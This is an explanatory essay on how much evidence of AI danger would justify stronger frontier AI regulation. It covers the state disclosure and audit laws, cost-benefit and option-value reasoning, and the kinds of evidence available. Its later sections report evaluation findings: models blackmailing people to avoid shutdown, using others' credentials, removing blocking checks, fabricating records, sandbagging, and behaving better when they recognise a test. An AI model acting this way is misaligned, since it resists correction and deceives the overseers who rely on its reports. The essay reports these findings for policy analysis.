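# What evidence of danger would justify stronger AI regulation, and how specific the threat must be

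## The question and the range of possible rules

Frontier AI regulation governs frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted such laws, and all three rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. None of the laws lets an official block a model because it looks dangerous. Some lawmakers and researchers want governments to require tests, block releases or even halt training. The dispute is largely about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it takes such steps.

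Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gave the dispute its present form. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would one day be warranted. He made that action depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that could address it. Until then he wanted limited rules, partly because they would help to show whether the evidence for stronger ones exists. By June 2026 he held that disclosure alone was no longer enough.

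### What the formulation asks for

Amodei's sentence packs several conditions together, and a danger can meet one of them and fail another.

Strength of evidence is how well the facts support the claim that a model could do great harm. Amodei wrote that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to pay significant costs voluntarily. In his view, a law needs stronger evidence because it imposes costs on other companies too, including many that do not believe in the risk.

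Imminence is how soon the harm would occur. A government that faces a well-proven but distant danger has time to wait and learn. A threat is concrete if someone can describe the harm as a course of events, rather than only infer it from theory. Amodei rejects the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power because it lacks this concreteness. He thinks its proponents mistake a conceptual argument about incentives for proof.

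Specificity, unlike concreteness, concerns the remedy. Whoever drafts the rule has to know who or what would cause the harm, how, and which measure would stop it. Amodei wrote that "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens" to worry that AI systems might turn against their developers. But a legislature does need something close to one, because it has to tell developers what to do. A danger could therefore be grave and credible and still fail his test for binding rules. He answers that disclosure should supply the missing detail over time, which works only if the detail arrives before the harm.

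Later in the essay he adds that if truly strong evidence emerges, "then rules should be proportionately strong". Under this view, regulation has no single threshold, and evidence that justifies an outside audit may fall far short of justifying a halt to training. The appropriate rules can also differ from one danger to the next. Amodei already thought in January that the time for targeted legislation on biological weapons might be "approaching soon", while on misbehaving AI systems he asked only for transparency. He did not say how to measure any of these conditions, so two people can accept all of them and still disagree about whether they have been met.

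### Why he wanted to wait

His first reason is that government action differs in kind from a company's own precautions. It can destroy economic value, and it coerces people who doubt the risk, and he concedes that "there is some chance they are right". His second reason is backlash. He says the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without enough evidence to justify them. In his view, this helped cause the political swing that followed, in which enthusiasm for AI drove many decisions and concern about risk dropped away.

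The third reason is that a legislature might impose tests that waste time without making anyone safer, which Amodei calls "safety theater", and so discredit the next attempt at regulation. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary code that ties safeguards to what a model can do. He wrote that Anthropic found "over and over again" that lines which seemed important in advance looked silly in retrospect. This is the best supported of his reasons because it comes from practice, although he gives no example of such a line.

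A footnote adds that the search for evidence must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Published test results can meet this condition if developers have to publish the reassuring ones along with the alarming ones, but a scheme that recorded only accidents could hardly do so.

Amodei runs a company that the rules would bind, and Anthropic supported and helped to craft the California and New York laws. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, advised policymakers to keep some scepticism, since Amodei has "significant skin in the game". That interest could lead him to favour light rules, which spare Anthropic expense, or common rules, which stop rivals from undercutting it. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. In some models these account for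 close to 5% of the running cost, and nothing obliges competitors to keep theirs. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has no such stake and would require stronger evidence than Amodei would. He would have regulators intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier" and would write expiry dates into the statutes.

### From pledges to outside audits

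The weakest intervention is a voluntary commitment. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a nonbinding pledge under which companies monitor their models' capabilities, hire outside auditors and give a board committee oversight of the results. Companies can abandon such a pledge at any time, so they lose only some money if the danger proves unreal. The usual objection is that they can also abandon it if the danger is real.

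Disclosure laws answer part of that objection. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the bill would have placed duties on developers before training began, and that Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. California then enacted a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025. It follows the approach Amodei proposes, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as structured transparency first, to build the evidence base for later regulation.

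SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used to train them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, puts the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for danger. The legislature acknowledged this when it found that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and it ordered a yearly review of the definitions.

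California places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about it, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. However, California sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. The developer writes it and may change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

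Under the California and New York laws, a company below the revenue line that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on it and notify the state of serious incidents. Amodei's statement that the laws "do not apply at all" to companies below that line is therefore not quite right, although the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

If the danger turns out not to be real, disclosure will have taken staff time and caused some delay. Anthropic's own reports on new models often run to hundreds of pages, and Amodei says the effort could have gone into gaining a commercial advantage. Even disclosure requirements meet resistance. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers above the same compute threshold to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after the White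 House said it was "categorically opposed". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers, though one of its two sponsors has since published a summary according to which more protective state laws would stand.

Incident reporting is even less of a burden in a safe world, because a developer with no incidents has nothing to report. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, and Illinois has copied it. The statutes define these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds require that someone has already been harmed or that a catastrophe has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased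 catastrophic risk. Many near misses, which reveal a route to serious harm without causing much, would therefore go unreported, even though a legislature waiting for evidence would most want to see them.

When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amodei's complaint, by contrast, is about the precision of the threat rather than of the rule. The amended act, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

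The next step up is third-party evaluation, in which an organisation other than the developer tests the model or audits the developer. California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use third parties. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires an annual outside audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the terms. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, the auditor's payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

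The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act but does not have to test whether the model is dangerous, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) nevertheless describes the law as part of a broader move from self-reporting to verification. That seems fair, because an outsider who reads the unredacted file can catch a false statement that the public cannot. If the danger is unreal, companies will still have paid the auditors' fees, more people will have had access to trade secrets, and the audits will have used scarce expertise. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors lack the technical knowledge and AI researchers often lack audit experience. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed a similar audit requirement until 2030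 to give the auditing field time to grow, according to the Assembly committee, but the final law dropped the requirement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
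| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois legislators passed the law without waiting for a demonstrated danger. Senator Mary Edly-Allen defended it as a way to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. That argument is reasonable for a rule that imposes so little burden, but it gets harder to make as the burden grows.

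### From compulsory tests to a halt

In the United States, the stronger measures are mostly proposals. Jonathan Tam's *United States* lists bipartisan bills in Congress that would require evaluations before a model's release and mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None has become law. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that their AI policy was still unclear.

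Compulsory testing delays every model, including harmless ones. The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary review process for new frontier models, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. The larger worry is that tests may not measure what matters, because a model could pass by behaving well only when tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests.

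A test has force when an official can act on the result. Among American proposals, the bills' provisions for suspending a system come closest to a power to block a release. If the danger isn't real, the public goes without the product for as long as the block lasts, and a suspension after release also disrupts everyone who has come to depend on the system.

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it starts, so the burden of proof moves from the state to the company. Under the final text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles licensing, but it is a registration requirement because the statement identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contacts. A true licence would depend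 on safety, and would cost much more if the fear behind it were mistaken. Every applicant would pay, and established firms are the most able to do so. Frazier warns that high compliance costs favour incumbents in this way.

The strictest rule would be a halt to training. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. A needless halt would give up whatever the untrained models would have contributed to medicine, science and ordinary work, and the loss would grow every month.

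Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build what one company gave up and authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. Better proof of danger would not by itself remove that obstacle, since a government would also need some way to make its rivals stop. He does think a "slight moderation" of the pace is possible. If democracies deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, they gain a lead, which he puts at a few years at most, and can use that time to build more carefully.

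## The costs of acting too early and too late

A government considering a binding rule or order that restricts AI developers can make two mistakes. It can act and later learn that the danger was not real, having imposed costs on companies and the public for nothing. Or it can hold back and then suffer a harm that the restriction would have prevented. How much evidence it should demand depends on how harmful each mistake would be compared with the other.

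### A simple threshold

Suppose a harm would cost society L and will happen with probability p if the government does not adopt the rule. This probability should account for the precautions companies would take anyway. The rule costs C, which includes the expense of compliance and the value of any products the public gets late or never gets. The rule removes a fraction e of the risk.

Without the rule, the expected loss is pL. With the rule, the expected loss falls to (1 − e)pL, but society also pays C. The rule is therefore worth adopting when epL is greater than C, or in other words when

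p > C / (eL)

In an invented example, a rule costs $2 billion, the harm would cost $500 billion, and the rule removes 40% of the risk. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of harm is above 2 / (0.4 × 500), or 1%. If the drafters have misunderstood the threat and the rule removes only 5% of the risk at the same cost, that threshold rises to 8%.

A legislature that understands a threat well can therefore act on weaker evidence that the harm will occur. If everyone agreed the probability was 3%, only the well-aimed rule would be worth adopting. Amodei treats strong evidence and enough knowledge to write good rules as separate conditions, but the formula shows that more of one can make up for less of the other, up to a point. In the example, a rule that removes less than 0.4% of the risk is not worth $2 billion even if the harm is certain.

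A badly aimed rule is a realistic worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei discusses the trouble Anthropic had with its own voluntary code. He writes that when safety requirements are set out in a fixed list, the ones that matter very little are likely to take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement. In the formula's terms, such a list has a high C and a low e, so it could fail the test even if the danger were quite likely.

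The table applies the formula to four imaginary rules against the same $500 billion harm. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Cost | Share of risk removed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $50 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Well-aimed testing | $2 billion | 40% | 1% |
| Badly aimed testing | $2 billion | 5% | 8% |
| Halt to training | $100 billion | 90% | 22% |

A halt removes the most risk but requires by far the strongest evidence. The 22% threshold is too low if the government could adopt the well-aimed testing rule instead. Moving from that rule to a halt costs another $98 billion and removes another 50% of the risk, so it is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 39%. This arithmetic underlies Amodei's view that rules should be proportionate to the evidence.

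Developers who made the same calculation for themselves would count only the losses that fall on them. Many potential harms from AI fall on other people, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. A company with a smaller L would rationally take fewer precautions than society would want, even if it agreed with the government about every probability.

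### The option of waiting

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually also wait, learn more and decide later.

Suppose experts see a 5% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous and, if it is, a 30% chance that it causes the $500 billion harm. The overall probability is then 1.5%, above the 1% threshold for the well-aimed testing rule. Adopting the rule now costs $2 billion and saves $3 billion on average, for a net gain of $1 billion.

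But suppose a year-long study would settle whether the models are dangerous. A government that waits for the study has a 95% chance of learning that it doesn't need the rule, in which case it spends nothing on it. Otherwise it adopts the rule, which is then worth $58 billion after costs. Waiting is therefore worth $2.9 billion on average, $1.9 billion more than acting now. That difference is the value of information, the most the government should pay for the study.

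This assumes that no harm can occur while the study runs. If some of the risk falls within that year, waiting gives up part of the rule's benefit, and once about 63% of the risk falls within it, acting now is better. There is much less reason to wait if the government can undo the rule, because a mistaken rule then costs companies much less. If the government could repeal the rule after a reassuring study, and companies then recovered 90% of their costs, acting now would be better once about 6% of the risk fell within the year.

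Economists first worked out this logic for the natural environment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied decisions to develop land that nobody could later restore. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A planner who relies on today's average estimate of the consequences, and ignores the chance to learn more, will be too quick to develop. The correction for this error is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it arises only where there is an opportunity to learn.

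Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, work through an example in which an irreversible development pays on average but may turn out to be harmful. The quasi-option value, or the value of waiting, is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, because a planner who waited could still avoid that loss. They add that, contrary to a common misreading, this value is only one consideration among several, and if the immediate gains from development are large enough, it is right to go ahead despite the irreversibility.

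A regulation can be an irreversible commitment too, so this argument does not necessarily favour restraint with AI. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, writes that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". Firms cannot recover the money they have spent on compliance, which favours waiting, but environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting early.

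In Pindyck's numerical example, a policy that ends emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so by ordinary cost-benefit analysis the government should adopt it at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether the pollutant does 50% less or 50% more damage than it now appears to do. Waiting for that information is better than acting at once by $87 million. If the pollution clears naturally at half the rate, so that the damage lasts longer, acting at once is better by $162 million.

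Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty favours waiting if the average estimate of the damage stays the same. When the possible outcomes are no damage or double the current estimate, waiting is better by $506 million. A government that waits will still adopt the policy if the news is bad, but it saves the money if the news is good. This result does not carry over easily to AI catastrophes. The pollution in his example builds up gradually, and the government can still act effectively after ten years. If the worst outcome could arrive during the delay and could not be repaired, greater uncertainty might be a reason to act sooner.

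With AI, acting too late and acting too early can both cause harm that can't be undone. Late regulation can't reverse deaths from an engineered pandemic, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. If regulators hold back a useful system, patients who die in the meantime gain nothing from its later release. Laws are also hard to undo, and Amodei points out that a company can revise its own safety framework much more easily. The best time to act therefore depends heavily on how quickly people learn about the danger compared with how quickly it develops. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches this conclusion for climate policy, where waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping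 points favour early action.

Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead, but the reasoning above assumes that information arrives while the government waits. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, an oil company off the Californian coast has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. When only development yields the information, the case for some development is stronger. They thought research could more often proceed separately, as when biologists study a forest's medicinal plants without felling it.

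Researchers can study existing AI models while larger ones are held back, but some problems appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A government that kept every new model off the market would avoid such harms but might not learn about them.

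*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both ways of learning together. In the model, a firm, such as an AI company, decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about the harm or gain too much from success.

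They propose an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. It raises or holds the cap as information comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows it. A firm stays below the cap only if it sees value in waiting, and in the model its caution also benefits society. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon.

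This supports gradual limits as an alternative to choosing between a ban and free release. But the guarantee covers what the regulator does not know about the firm, and to set the cap, the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much harm it would do. The model also includes only one firm, so it leaves out rivals abroad that would ignore the limit.

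### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but does not know what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake.

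Amodei mentions this dilemma when explaining why Anthropic supported only modest rules at first. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not yet see what form they would take. People who looked only at what models could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app. Besides disclosure laws, Anthropic backed export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs. Amodei concedes that these measures were "not enough", but says they seemed to be all that was possible.

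Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues do not choose between the two courses because their report's mandate excludes policy recommendations.

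They attribute the dilemma partly to gaps in science and partly to information that developers withhold. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict how a new model will behave, and no law can produce that knowledge on demand. But developers already know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests. If companies have commercial reasons to withhold this information, waiting will not reveal it, but a disclosure law can, so this part of the dilemma is fairly easy to remedy.

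The danger of waiting depends on whether AI improves steadily or in jumps. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warned that sudden leaps in capability could make it impossible to reduce the associated risks in time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, holds that large jumps are unusual as long as the inputs to AI development grow continuously. The paper therefore favors putting off work on some risks until the relevant capabilities are closer, when precautions are easier to design and some worries may have proved unfounded. For severe harms, however, it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence, although it accepts that early precautions are more likely to be counterproductive. It also acknowledges that progress may speed up, which could leave little time to respond even without sudden jumps.

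### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a well-known principle for this kind of uncertainty. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This mild version rules out one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and by asking for cost-effective measures it leaves room for a calculation like the one above. Stronger versions would restrict any activity that may cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe.

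Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that they give no guidance because every course of action, including regulation and doing nothing, carries some risk. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which also kills people. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both choices. In Sunstein's view, people think it gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

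A strict precautionary principle has the same problem when applied to AI. It would rule out training new models because of the risks, but it would also rule out a halt, because halting might mean losing medical research and the lead over authoritarian states.

Sunstein proposed a narrower form of precaution, the "anti-catastrophe principle," for cases in which the worst outcome would be catastrophic and regulators cannot assign probabilities to it. They may then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. He added that they should still consider cost and avoid creating a comparable danger.

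This version fits some AI policies better than others. At worst, compulsory testing of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would waste companies' money and delay products, which is tolerable. The version fits a lasting halt in democratic countries alone less clearly, because people who fear authoritarian rivals think the halt could also lead to catastrophe. Regulators who use maximin must still judge likelihood, because people can imagine a disaster from almost any technology and regulators have to decide which worst cases are plausible enough to count.

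### Probabilities that nobody can check

The formula needs a value for p, and it is doubtful that anyone can supply one for the worst AI outcomes. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they argue against using estimates of human extinction from AI to justify restrictions.

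Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. One way is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and its governance. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

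Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record spent months debating such risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median forecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament.

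A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show whether to trust their estimates of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good except that they never give a figure below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

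Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the formula itself, because the threshold shrinks as L grows. If the loss in the invented example were $500 trillion rather than $500 billion, the well-aimed testing rule would be worth its cost at a probability of 0.001%. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any cost, so the formula supports every restriction and can't help in choosing among them. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational.

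Their last argument is about legitimacy. They write that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts open models has to justify the restriction to the people it disadvantages, and citing an unexplained number does not justify it.

They conclude that governments should adopt policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this into a case for resilience, which Bengio and colleagues describe as society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Examples include faster repair of software flaws and better disease surveillance. Such measures reduce L or close off several routes to harm at once, and they would be useful against dangers unrelated to AI. The government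 therefore needs less precise knowledge of the threat to justify them. But resilience has limits, since a society cannot recover from extinction and some defences take years to build.

The objection is strong against anyone who puts a single figure for extinction into the formula, but weaker against other uses. Cyberattacks and disease outbreaks have long histories, which give at least a starting point for estimating how AI might worsen them. If nobody can show that the probability is above a threshold, the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that it is below. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This means that e is probably negative for restrictions, a claim that needs as much support as any claim about p.

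A government can often decide using a range of probabilities rather than an exact one, because it needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Suppose credible estimates for the $500 billion harm run from 0.2% to 5%. In the invented table, disclosure is worth its cost at every estimate in that range, while the badly aimed test and the halt are not worth theirs at any. Only the result for the well-aimed test depends on which estimate is right, so further research on p would be most useful there. This also answers part of the legitimacy objection, because a rule that is worth its cost even on the sceptic's estimate does not depend on a belief that the sceptic rejects.

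Another reply is to start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (as a required nutrition label does). They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. If the threshold for a process rule is set badly and covers the wrong company, the result is some unnecessary paperwork for that company.

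The simple formula undervalues these rules because it counts only the risk that a rule removes directly. A reporting duty may remove very little risk and still be worth imposing if it leads the legislature to a better decision later, as the year-long study does in the example above. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a similar approach called adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls.

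Critics of process rules object that they will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A more serious problem is that a legislature may pass these lighter rules and never revisit them, or revisit them too slowly to matter. Reports and registers do little to prevent harm that occurs before anyone acts on them.

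## What counts as evidence, and who must prove the case

Disclosure laws will produce test results, audits and incident reports. Some will show only that a harm is possible, and others that a model could cause it. Very few will show how often it would happen. A legislature has to distinguish between these findings when it judges how strong the case for a restriction is. It also has to decide whether the regulator or the developer loses when the evidence is unclear.

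### From theory to realised harm

A theoretical argument can show that a danger is possible and suggest where to look for it. Casper and colleagues point to early research on the ozone layer and global warming, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, leading people to check. Theoretical arguments usually fail because of an assumption nobody noticed. The classic argument that AI systems will seek power, for example, assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. This weakens the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, but Amodei thinks some of those motives could turn destructive too. An untested argument of this kind can justify funding research, but a legislature can't use it to determine how likely the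 harm is.

A capability test sets a model tasks and scores the results. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested and whether the test supports the claim. The paper's example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those subjects. Some developers have gone further and claimed that their models can reason about science at a graduate level, which the test doesn't establish.

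The same inference from test score to practical ability is riskier when the test is of dangerous abilities, since a model that answers questions about viruses correctly may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. A low score is even harder to interpret, because the testers may have asked badly or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Danger can also build up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-question tests and counts of refusals may not reveal how a model behaves in real use.

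Other experiments set out to provoke bad behaviour. In one of Anthropic's, researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same. OpenAI uses AI agents to audit its models for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such results show that a model can behave badly under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise, a limit that РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes in its account of OpenAI's audits.

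Critics say that the laboratory experiments entrap the model, because researchers build a situation that logically implies bad behaviour and then express surprise when it occurs. Amodei replies that ordinary training may also contain traps, which developers would recognise only in retrospect. His best example is an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments, where Claude could cheat but had been told not to. According to Amodei, Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person" and then behaved destructively in other ways.

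This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the experiments are worthless, but they still don't measure how often the problem occurs. Anthropic also fixed the problem easily, by telling the model that cheating in training was welcome because it exposed flaws in the environments. The episode is therefore a much stronger argument for a duty to search for and report such problems than for a halt to training.

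A controlled trial with human participants can measure uplift, which is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how many in each group complete a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, the researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the model.

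These trials are slow and expensive. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% with it, researchers need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A smaller trial may miss a real effect, and developers may release stronger models before a large one ends. Volunteers also differ from terrorists, so a trial can't show how many people who could use a model to make a biological weapon would actually try. Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears about these weapons is that few may try, though he calls this "very flimsy protection".

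Near misses come from real use, so nobody can dismiss them as artificial. Infobae describes one in which a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to the monitoring system's notifications as well and turned off security alerts. The incident shows one way oversight can fail, but it is not evidence that the model was trying to escape oversight. The number of known near misses depends on who looks for them and who has to report them.

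People sometimes take near misses as reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Hot gas had damaged the same type of seal on earlier shuttle flights, but managers treated the safe landings as a sign that the design could tolerate the damage.

Realised harm proves that a danger exists, but it may not show how much AI contributed, since a criminal who used a chatbot might have managed with a search engine. For catastrophes, proof of this kind also comes too late. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made this point about critics of SB 1047 who objected that there was no evidence yet of such disasters. Even Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, said the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Insisting on realised harm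 is reasonable for something like fraud, where a government can learn from the first cases how to protect everyone else, but for a rare and enormous harm it means accepting the first occurrence.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This weakens the evidence from both tests and laboratory experiments, and the problem is getting worse. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. Over one experimental training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

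In the same study, the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models were less likely to act covertly when they took the situation for a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

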